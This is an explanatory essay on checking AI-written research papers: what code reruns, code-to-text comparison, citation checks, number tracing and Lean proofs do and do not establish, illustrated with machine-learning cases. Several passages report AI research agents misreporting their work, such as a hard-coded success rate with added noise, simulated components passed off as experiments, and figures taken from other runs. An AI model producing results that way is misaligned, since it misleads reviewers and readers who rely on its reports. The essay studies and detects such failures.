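# When the numbers check out and the conclusion does not: misplaced trust in AI-written papers

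## What gets checked in an AI-written paper, and what a pass establishes

An AI-written paper is a research paper whose experiments, analysis and text come mostly or wholly from an AI system. The system is usually a research agent, which is a language model that can operate a computer. It plans a study, writes and runs the code, and reports the results with little human help. Such systems have produced complete papers since 2024. Machine learning suits them especially well because its experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory.

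An AI agent leaves behind code, data, logs and tables of results as it works, and these files make some checks easy. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the code or search the logs for a number that appears in the paper. These are component checks, because each covers only one part of the paper. A paper can pass every component check and still draw a conclusion that its own results do not support.

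### From code to framing

Suppose an agent tries to improve a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The network's features (the numbers it computes about an image on the way to a decision) tend to rise and fall together, which makes them redundant. To penalise this, the agent adds a regulariser, an extra term in the quantity that training minimises, which grows with the correlation between features. The agent trains the network with and without the regulariser, tests both versions on 10,000 images not used in training, and writes that the regulariser raises accuracy from 81.2% to 82.1% "because it makes features less redundant".

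That sentence in the abstract rests on several different things. The first is the code, a training script with a switch that turns the penalty on. The script writes a number to a results file, 0.821, which means 8,210 images right, against 8,120 without the penalty. The stated result, "The regulariser raises accuracy", goes further than the number. It depends on the assumptions that the two training runs differ only in the penalty and that the 90-image difference is more than luck. The explanation is about a mechanism inside the network, not accuracy. In the discussion section, the agent draws a general conclusion from one network and one dataset, that penalising redundancy helps image classifiers. The introduction frames redundancy as a neglected obstacle to machine learning and the new penalty as a step towards removing it.

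The explanation, the general conclusion and the framing are interpretive claims, meaning claims about why results occurred, how far they hold or why they matter. Each needs what the philosopher Stephen Toulmin called a warrant, an assumption that justifies the step from a result to a conclusion. For the "because" in the abstract, the warrant is roughly that if the penalty lowers the correlation and accuracy goes up, the lower correlation caused the rise. Nothing in the results file tests that assumption. The same penalty might also shrink the network's weights, and smaller weights can raise accuracy by themselves.

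A reader who learns that a paper's code reran perfectly will probably trust its explanation of the results a little more too. This is called credibility spillover, a rise in trust in an unchecked claim because another part of the same paper passed a check. Part of the rise may be earned, meaning that the check justifies it. An explanation of a gain that never happened would be worthless, so confirming the gain rules out one way the explanation could fail. The rest of the rise is unearned. To tell the two apart, a reader needs a fairly exact idea of what each check establishes.

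### Rerunning the code

The inputs are the agent's code and data, ideally with the same software versions and the same random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. If the reported figures come out again, the check has passed. This is the plainest form of reproduction, which means obtaining the reported numbers again from the same data, with the same code or with code rewritten from the paper. (Replication, which tests a finding on new data, is a different and harder thing.)

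For the regulariser paper, a pass would show that the agent did not invent or mistype 81.2% and 82.1%, and that its files are enough to reproduce them. It would not show what the code computes. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a submission to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as main author. The submission's results table gave a success rate, the share of trials in which the system reached its goal within a step limit, of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed base rate of 0.85, so anyone who reran it would get a figure near 85% every time.

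### Rewriting the analysis from the text

In a more demanding check, a second analyst, human or machine, redoes the analysis without the original code, using only the data and the written description of the method, and compares the results. AI agents are now good enough at this to make it practical on a large scale, though the best evidence comes from social science, not machine learning.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues took 48 economics and political science papers whose results human checkers had already reproduced. A language model extracted each paper's methods and left out all results and conclusions. Agents then received the data, the methods and blank copies of the tables, wrote a program for each table, and filled in the cells. Across seven combinations of model and software, 78% to 91% of the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original;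 guessing "positive" every time would have scored 68%. For the best combination, more than 80% of coefficients fell within the original's 95% confidence interval, but only 43% came within 2% of the published value.

The most common reason the agents' results diverged from the published ones was that the paper described its own analysis incompletely or wrongly. One paper did not explain which code in the dataset stood for Democrats, so one agent guessed wrong while another guessed right and got closer to the published result. A pass can therefore depend partly on luck, and a failure can result from a poor description of the analysis rather than a wrong finding.

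Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, ran a looser version of the exercise on 180 studies. They gave the model, Claude Opus 4.7, the paper, the data and one specific claim to test, and it produced a usable effect size for 169 of the studies. It reached the original study's qualitative conclusion in 80% of those, but its effect size matched the original in only 24%. A match meant being within 0.05 in Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in units of standard deviation. Some studies had only replication data to work with, which lowered the match rate. The conclusions agreed more often mostly because they were sorted into just three labels (support, opposite or inconclusive).

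Holtdirk and colleagues compared the model with human reanalysts on 82 of the studies. The model matched the original conclusion in 95% of them and the people in 83%. For effect size within the strict tolerance, the figures were 40% and 28%. The people were free to choose their own defensible methods, while the model was instructed to follow the paper, so the gap does not show that the model is the more accurate analyst. Given only the abstract, the model still recovered 22% of effect sizes, against 24% with the full text, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the methods section was any good.

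Two years earlier, in 2024, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and had them reproduce published results using the original code (*Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, 2025). Teams that had to work entirely through ChatGPT, then running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had a success rate 57 percentage points below that of teams without AI. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but agents that write the whole analysis themselves and usually get the sign right are plainly much more capable.

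If an independent program written from the text of the regulariser paper also gave about 82.1%, the number would not depend on an undocumented quirk of the agent's code. But both programs would still share the design described in the text. If the agent had tuned the training settings for the penalised network, left the plain one on defaults, and described this accurately, the new program would reproduce the unfair comparison along with the gain.

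### Comparing the code with the described method

A checker, usually a language model, compares the paper with its code and looks for discrepancies. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) defines a discrepancy as a meaningful conflict between the method in the publication and its implementation: the code does something different, contains a critical step missing from the text, or lacks a step that the text describes. Ordinary bugs do not count. In one example, the paper describes a network that scales and shifts its features by learned amounts, but the code first maps both amounts into the range from 0 to 1. Such code can run without errors and perform well while implementing a different method from the one in the paper.

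A pass on this check would mean that the 82.1% belongs to the penalty the agent wrote down in its equations, not to some variant. The value of a clean report depends on how many discrepancies the checker would have caught, and checkers have a modest record. Baumgärtner and Gurevych assembled 635 discrepancies, of which 92 were real ones from code-sharing sites and reproducibility reports and 543 were planted by a language model. The best of 22 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of the real ones. Both models have since had successors, but on these figures "no discrepancy found" is weak evidence that none exists.

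FabScore, the system that caught the hard-coded success rate, combines this comparison with rerunning. A coding agent extracts every numerical result and figure label from a paper, reads the code for contradictions, runs whatever it cannot settle by reading, and gives each claim a verdict. Chen and colleagues applied it to 144 AI-written papers containing 6,978 such claims:

| Verdict | Share of claims |
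|---|---|
| Verified by reading or running the code | 50.0% |
| Unverifiable, for want of code or evidence | 28.8% |
| Experiment differs from the description | 16.8% |
| Reported result differs from the actual output | 3.0% |
| Data differ from the description | 1.4% |

They call the last three "fabrication", 21.2% in all, though the word covers any mismatch, whether accidental or deliberate. In most of these cases, the experiments in the code are not the ones the paper describes, often because a simulated or hard-coded value replaces a component that the agent did not build. Six researchers checked the flagged claims in 30 of the papers and confirmed 142 of 144. Nobody searched those papers for mismatches that FabScore had missed, so there is less evidence for the half marked "verified" than for the flagged fifth. Still, reading the code reveals mismatches that reading the paper does not.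 On the conference submissions, AI reviewers had missed more than 85% of the mismatches that FabScore detected.

### Checking citations

The weak form of this check establishes that each work in the reference list exists. A stronger form also uses the cited works to establish that they support the sentences that cite them. The difference is large in practice. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, cite a 2023 audit of commercial search engines that generate answers with references, which found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences.

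Suppose the regulariser paper opens with "redundant features are known to harm accuracy" and cites three articles. Passing the weak check means that the three articles exist. Passing the strong check means that they found such harm in the networks they studied. Neither check establishes whether redundancy was harming this particular network. Claim drift is an unresolved mismatch between a paper's claim and the sources, code or experiments cited for it. It can occur even when every reference is genuine, for instance when a paper presents a cautious finding about one kind of network as "known".

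### Why checks gather where the answers are definite

The designers of these checks acknowledge what they leave out. Chen and colleagues limit FabScore to numerical results and figure labels because these are concrete and checkable by running code. Kohler and colleagues leave figures out of their main analysis because comparing graphs requires a vision model of uncertain reliability, whereas a program can compare tables cell by cell. Baumgärtner and Gurevych include only discrepancies that explicit evidence could confirm.

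These are sensible things to check, because a check needs a right answer that two people would agree on, preferably one that a program can look up, such as whether a file contains 0.821. An explanation like "because it makes features less redundant" can't be looked up. To test it, someone would have to design a new experiment, perhaps with a different penalty that shrinks the weights by the same amount but leaves the correlations alone, and then argue about whether the comparison was fair. That takes far more work, and the result is a judgement rather than a clear pass or fail.

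The most heavily checked parts of a paper are the easiest to check, and agents also seem to be getting better at them. In the FabScore data, 13 of 30 papers from the AI Scientist, a 2024 system, contained at least one mismatch, compared with 3 of 30 from FARS, a 2026 system. The systems differ in more than age, but if the trend holds, AI-written papers will soon normally pass checks on their numbers, whatever the quality of their reasoning.

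### Tracing a number to a log

Alfaqeeh and colleagues show that finding a reported number in an agent's files does not establish that the agent did the work, although this looks like the most clear-cut of the component checks. Older tools could only test whether the numbers within a paper were consistent with one another, because conventional papers come without their logs. A checker with the agent's complete working directory can look for the number itself.

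Annotators hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions in the public files of Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings, such as tolerances, or extraction errors. The annotators could trace 158 of the remaining 211 to the result that the sentence or table described, but this is not an estimate of the typical rate, because the sample deliberately favoured numbers that an automatic checker had approved. The main finding is that most of the 53 unsupported numbers were misplaced: 47 were in the available files but belonged to a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and only 6 were not in those files at all. After weighting to represent the whole population of numbers, the misplaced share of unsupported numbers is 81%.

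One agent reported an error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the figure was a standard deviation from another run. A fidelity of 0.9992 credited to the proposed method came from the baseline. A single seed's result was reported as the mean over three seeds. The only match for an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

A test that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers in the labelled samples. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tried it on decoys, which were deliberately wrong values made by changing the last digits of reported numbers, and 88% of them matched something too. Agents' files hold thousands of numbers, so a value with two or three significant digits will usually turn up somewhere. The regulariser paper's logs, for example, might record accuracy after each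 of 200 passes through the training data, for several seeds, with and without the penalty. The figure 0.821 could easily appear a dozen times in those logs, including in the runs without the penalty.

Their own checker therefore tests whether a number's surroundings match as well as its value. For each number in the paper it collects the nearby words, or in a table the row label, column header and caption. For each matching value in the result files it collects the words in the file path and in the label attached to the value. It then scores the overlap:

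score = (words in common) ÷ (√(distinct words in both sets together) × √(words around the claim))

The division keeps long, generic labels from scoring well just because they contain many words. A number must score at least 0.12 and also score higher than its decoys, which are up to ten neighbouring values scored the same way. For 82.1, the decoys would include 81.9 and 82.3. If a decoy scores at least as high as the real value, the match might be a coincidence, and the checker issues no certificate.

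In one submission, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found 0.87487 in an output file under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored the match 0.38, and certified the result. Another agent reported 0.1000, a value that occurred 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the result. The human annotators, who had not seen the verdicts, agreed with the checker in both cases.

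The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators judged 78 of those traceable, a precision of 92% (95% interval, 84% to 97%). On submissions held back until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 results it certified were traceable. After weighting to the full population, the checker certifies only 23% of numerical results. Most of the results it leaves uncertified are traceable too (19 of 31 in the held-back sample), so a missing certificate is a reason to check a result but not evidence that it is wrong.

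Given the same evidence, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, where the checker accepted 7. Among the labelled results not used for tuning, both methods approved 52, of which 51 were traceable.

Readers can also mistake a pass on some of a paper's numbers for a pass on all of them. The benchmark's official judge, a language model, applied about 2.4 number-tracing criteria to each submission, so it looked at only a handful of headline figures. Papers by one agent, also built on Opus 5.5, did well on these criteria. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their checker over 99 submissions, it certified only 14% of that agent's numbers, against 76% for the most traceable agent. They hypothesize that the headline figures were right and much of the rest was loosely sourced, but they did not label enough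 of that agent's claims to be sure.

Certifying a number establishes only that the files support the number and the paper's description of it. If 82.1% were certified, the files would support it as the test accuracy of the network with the penalty. Alfaqeeh and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not cover whether the experiment was sound.

### When the check covers the conclusion

Mathematics offers a contrast. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if each step follows by the rules of logic. A pass therefore establishes the theorem itself, because the program has checked every inference that leads to it.

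A prominent example is OpenAI's AI-written proof, announced on 26 October 2026, that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Anthropic announced the same day that one of its models had also disproved the hypothesis. Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, called it the week's big news in a post titled "The Exponential Time Refutation". The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a long list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, faster methods can only lower the exponent to some fixed fraction of n. The proof checker Lean accepted OpenAI's proof, and Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n). Because √log n grows without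 limit, that exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n, which the hypothesis rules out.

A reader can believe a formally checked theorem without going through its proof, but still has to read what it states. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a somewhat weaker time bound than the paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, but the Lean check does not cover the paper's exact bound. A reader who assumes it does is reading too much into the check, as people also do when they find a paper's number in a log.

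Reading the formal statement takes skill in this field. In a June post on Computational Complexity (2026), Fortnow wrote that complexity theory is "very messy to formulate technically", and that he could not get an AI to produce a full Lean proof even of a trivial fact about it. His pessimism was out of date by October, but the formulation is still messy. A formal claim about running time has to specify a model of a computer, how problems are written down for it and how its steps are counted, and a mistake in any of these would produce a valid proof of a different claim. At least there is not much to read. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on the company noze's blog about another batch of Lean-checked results, counts twelve formal statements to read in place of 249 pages.

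A Lean check does not establish why the theorem matters. Researchers had used the hypothesis in hundreds of papers to argue that various tasks, in databases and computational biology among other fields, cannot be done much faster. Refuting it removes the support for those arguments but does not show that the tasks are easy. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, says the result "may help guide the search for better algorithms" and adds that practical gains will need much more research. People will have to judge that interpretation themselves. At a million variables, √log n is still only about 4. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi some 25 years ago, told AFP in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he would have much preferred the refutation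 to come from a human who could explain the thinking behind it.

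## How a correct number can support a wrong conclusion in machine learning

Toulmin wanted to describe how people argue in practice, where few arguments have the form of a proof. In his best-known example, someone claims that a man named Harry is a British subject. When asked for grounds, the speaker offers data, that Harry was born in Bermuda. When asked how this supports the claim, the speaker must state the warrant, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The warrant has exceptions (both parents might have been foreigners), so the speaker qualifies the claim with "presumably".

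Harry's birth certificate establishes where he was born, but more certified copies of it would not establish what the law says about his nationality. Similarly, rerunning the regulariser paper's code confirms the 82.1% result but does not test the paper's explanation for it.

Machine learning papers seldom state their warrants, the assumptions that connect their results to their conclusions, because authors and readers usually share them, but sometimes a shared warrant is false. Such cases have been documented in at least five kinds of inference: explaining why a method works, crediting a gain to one ingredient of the training, treating a score as a measure of an ability, comparing a new method with an old one, and choosing which run to report. People wrote nearly all of the papers below, several before any AI system could have, so the problem predates AI authorship.

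### Explanation: batch normalisation

In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, a small addition that makes neural networks train much faster. A network is a stack of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and it trains on one batch of examples at a time. Batch normalisation rescales each of a layer's inputs to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across the batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. The benefit is easy to reproduce. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image classifier with and without it, and the version with it trained faster and did better on test images.

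Ioffe and Szegedy also tried to explain why batch normalisation speeds up training. As training adjusts the early layers, the distribution of inputs to the later layers keeps changing, so the later layers have to keep adapting. They called this internal covariate shift, and batch normalisation was supposed to reduce it by holding the mean and variance still. Many researchers accepted this explanation despite a missing premise, that steadier inputs are what speeds up training. As *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) recounts, Lipton and Steinhardt objected that nobody had rigorously shown this. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that the shift had no precise definition, which made the explanation hard to falsify.

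Santurkar and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps training by keeping each layer's inputs steady. After each batch normalisation layer, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every training step. This made the next layer's inputs shift more than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and far better than the one without. Adding the same amount of noise to the network without normalisation prevented it from training at all.

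They also tried a broader definition of the shift, in case the original had missed something. For each layer, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training would change that layer's weights, before and after updating all the earlier layers. If batch normalisation reduced the shift, the two gradients should have agreed more closely, but they agreed about as well as without it, or worse. In a 25-layer network with no non-linear steps, there was almost no shift without batch normalisation. With it, the two gradients were nearly unrelated, yet the network trained much better.

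"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" proposes that batch normalisation smooths the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A gradient computed at one point then remains a good guide further along, so training can take larger steps. The paper measures the smoothing and proves that it occurs under certain conditions. Three other ways of normalising gave similar smoothing and similar speed, even though they made the input distributions less stable than in a network without normalisation.

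Batch normalisation does speed up training, but the original explanation is now largely discounted as the main cause. Smoothing is the best-known replacement, but it is not a complete theory. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) proves the effect only "in certain situations", for instance when the batch is not too large. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a related account in which batch normalisation steers residual networks, whose layers have shortcuts around them, towards their shallower paths early in training. The smoothing explanation also assumes that smoothness causes the speed-up and does not just accompany it. Testing that fully would require changing the smoothness without changing anything else about the network, which is hard to do.

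### Attribution: rewards decided by a coin toss

Language models improve at mathematics partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution, giving a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. By 2025 several papers had proposed rewards that were easier to produce, tested them mainly on Alibaba's Qwen models, and attributed the rise in test scores to the new rewards. That conclusion assumes that the scores would not have risen without the information in the reward.

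Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, checked that assumption with rewards that carry little information or none. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems called MATH-500, and changed only the rule for giving out rewards:

| An answer earns the reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
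| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gave nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. On Llama and OLMo models, the uninformative rewards mostly did nothing or did harm. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, one that trains on the model's own majority answers and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not on others. Rerunning the original Qwen experiments would have reproduced the reported gains without showing whether the reward caused them.

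The cause of the gains is less clear. Shao and colleagues pointed to the model's existing habit of writing Python code and then the output it expected, although nothing ran the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and it got 60.9% of those right, against 28.0% of the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. Even without this training, its score rose to 64.4% when it was made to begin with "Let's solve this using Python". But the habit can't explain all the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without code, the gain from the box rule disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained. And in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two logic tasks even though it almost never wrote code.

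There is also the puzzle of how coin tosses could push a model in any direction. The training method, GRPO, turns each answer's reward into an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

With random rewards, each answer's advantage averages zero, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability should cancel. Shao and colleagues blamed the imbalance on clipping, a safeguard that stops pushing a word's probability once it has moved more than, say, 20% from its old value. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two words. A word with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6. A word at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so that limit never holds it back. On this account, clipping favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Oertell, Zhan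 and colleagues found the same bias in a toy problem with two equally good actions. GRPO drifted towards the action that was initially more likely, while a standard method did not.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree with Shao and colleagues about clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their Qwen runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Their runs without clipping often improved, while Shao and colleagues' runs without it did not improve in 650 steps. Shao and colleagues also report that unclipped runs improve or worsen by chance, depending on the random seed, so a few runs from either group can't settle the question.

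The model may instead have seen the test problems during training. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's completion rate fell to zero on a benchmark released after the model. Results from Shao and colleagues are also consistent with this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

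Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, while training with random rewards was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. They concluded that the main cause was contamination, the leaking of test problems into training data. This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Their answers are long decimals, and the correct reward gives partial credit for near misses.

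The starting score was also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised evaluations, and found that most had under-reported the untrained model's performance. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they cite 64.3% rather than 49.4%. If the trained model's score stayed at 70.8%, the gain from random rewards would shrink from 21.4 points to 6.5. But the 6.5 figure combines scores from two test set-ups, and the trained model might also score higher under the better one. Wu and colleagues found that much of the gain only brought the model up to the score it had already reached before training when tested without the official chat format. The *Spurious Rewards* team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points,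 also without training.

Even so, some of the effect remains. Chen, Li and colleagues got similar improvements on a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model, and took this as evidence against contamination. This evidence is weak because both the Llama model's base model and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500. The researchers prefer to explain the gains by the model's strength, since a model that is mostly right gives fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

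*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two saved versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general training and one from shortly afterwards, when training had moved on to curated, task-focused text. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each, and were then tested on synthetic arithmetic problems. With answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Leaked test problems can't fully explain gains on synthetic problems, and the number of wrongly rewarded answers can't explain why two versions trained on the same answers and rewards improved by different amounts. Mao and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on what the starting model can almost do already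 and on cues in the prompt. When they replaced the questions with random text, some runs still improved greatly as long as the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but none did without it.

In October 2026, *Checking the Checkers* still called the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. However, the original attribution no longer holds. A gain on a Qwen model shows that the model learned something from a new reward only if a random reward fails to produce the same gain and the result holds on other models and on fresh problems.

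### Measurement: puzzles and reasoning

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning models", language models that write out long working before they answer. The tests were puzzles that can be made larger by adding disks to move, checkers to swap, blocks to stack or travellers to take across a river. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while on medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both scored zero, and Shojaee and colleagues wrote that the reasoning models "ultimately encounter the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary models.

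Rerunning the puzzles would presumably give zeros again. Concluding from those zeros that the models' reasoning is limited requires assuming that a model able to work out the solution would have scored above zero. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as an author, disputed that assumption on two grounds.

One objection is that the full answer may be too long for a model to write out. In the disk puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the 15-disk answer would take more than 300,000 tokens. A model that could apply the method perfectly might still reach its output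 limit, or stop early because it detected that it would. The comment argues that the models did detect such limits to some extent.

The other objection is that some puzzles had no solution. In the classic river crossing puzzle, each traveller has a protector and must not be with other protectors unless their own is present. If the boat holds three, six or more pairs cannot all get across. An automatic scorer that accepts only a list of moves gives zero to a model that correctly answers "impossible".

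The comment was itself largely AI-written. In the acknowledgements, the human author thanks Claude Opus "for doing the bulk of the writing" and readers who spotted mismatched parentheses in an earlier draft. Correcting the parentheses could not show whether the objections explained all of the failures, and they probably don't. Eight disks need only 255 moves, which fit easily in one answer, so length doesn't explain a failure there.

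Several experiments would test the missing premise. The simplest is to drop the impossible puzzles and score the rest again. Another is to check whether accuracy on each puzzle holds up until the required answer nears the output limit, as it should if length is to blame. The comment also suggests accepting other forms of solution, such as a short program that prints the moves, to test whether a model can give the method without carrying it out. But many textbooks include programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model might have memorized one.

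AI systems have since written proofs like the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a general ceiling on machine reasoning looks much less plausible than it did in 2025. These proofs do not explain why those models failed on those puzzles.

Multiple-choice tests can mislead in a similar way. *Position* (2025) describes a base model (a language model trained only to continue text) that wrote the wrong option, "C", and then explained why C was wrong, as a textbook might. A scorer that checks only the first letter counts this as a failure of reasoning. The score correctly records the letter, but concluding that the model reasoned badly assumes it was trying to give the right answer.

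### Comparison: faster than an untuned baseline

A new method usually has to beat an old one, called the baseline. The unstated premise is that the old method got a fair chance, and for optimisers this was often false. An optimiser is the rule that decides how to change a network's weights at each training step. AdamW has been the standard optimiser for language models for years, although a series of papers reported alternatives that were 1.4 to 2 times as fast, meaning they reached the same loss with correspondingly less text. Switching would have saved a lot of money if the claims were true, yet hardly any large developer switched.

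*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that many papers reporting faster optimisers had compared them with AdamW run on settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 model. For a model of 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimiser could therefore appear to double the speed of training and be no better than AdamW with a different learning rate. Anyone who reran the code would get the same doubling, because the script contains the poor setting.

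Using the same settings for both methods doesn't solve this, because different optimisers need different settings. The best weight decay, for example, is about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and about 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues instead tuned eleven optimisers separately, changing one setting at a time and repeating until nothing improved. They did this for models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, so a comparison that stops early may pick the wrong winner.

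The new optimisers are a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the papers reported. Even the results of the careful comparison depend on its set-up. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar study at about the same time and ranked some of the optimisers differently. Wen and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per step, while Wen's used at least 400,000.

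The same problem occurs outside optimiser research. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten versions of LoRA, a way of adapting a language model by training a small set of added weights, and concluded that improper learning rates had given "a false sense of LoRA advancements". With proper tuning, the original LoRA often matched or beat its successors. McGreivy and Hakim, cited in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), examined 76 papers that claimed to solve certain physics equations faster with machine learning than with ordinary numerical methods, and found that 60 under-reported the ordinary methods' performance.

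### Selection: the best of 20 runs

The invented regulariser paper reports 82.1% with the penalty and 81.2% without, a gain of 0.9 points. Suppose the penalty has no effect. Both networks average 81.2% over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, because the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the images. The agent trains the penalised network with 20 seeds and, as some research agents do, reports only the best run.

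If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of n runs will beat the average by

expected lead = σ × cₙ, where cₙ = ∫ n x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here σ is the standard deviation, φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. The formula weights each possible score x by the chance that one run lands there and the other n − 1 fall below it, then adds up the results. For 20 runs, cₙ is about 1.87, so the expected lead is 0.5 × 1.87, or about 0.93 points, slightly more than the paper's whole gain. There is about a 52% chance that at least one of the 20 runs beats the average by 0.9 points or more.

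| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.25 |

The lead grows quickly over the first few runs and slowly after that, so an agent can find a publishable gain without many runs.

Rerunning the code will not reveal that the reported result was the best of 20 seeds. On the same hardware and software, the winning seed gives 82.1% every time. The number also traces to the right file, and the code matches the described method. If the agent did not keep the other 19 results, its files may contain no sign that they existed. The paper's conclusion depends on the reported run being typical, and the paper doesn't establish that.

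A checker could test the gain by training both networks 20 more times each with new seeds and comparing the averages. The difference would have a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/20), or about 0.16 points, so a real gain of 0.9 would stand out clearly, while a lucky one would drop to around zero. Comparing the best of 20 runs from each network would also remove the bias, but the result would be noisier. Either test takes 40 training runs, whereas rerunning the winner takes one.

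The random-reward experiments show how large the difference between the best run and the average can be. Among the 16 runs in which the later OLMo version learned from the earlier version's answers, the best went from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average gain was 4.5 points. In the regulariser example the best run has no real advantage, but the OLMo model that reached 80.0% may well be much better at those problems. Even so, someone who repeats the training with a new seed should not expect to get a model like it. Mao and colleagues report the average alongside the maximum, so readers can see the difference. If they had published only the best run and its seed, a rerun could still have reproduced the 80.0%.

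## Measurements of AI systems that compute correctly and interpret wrongly

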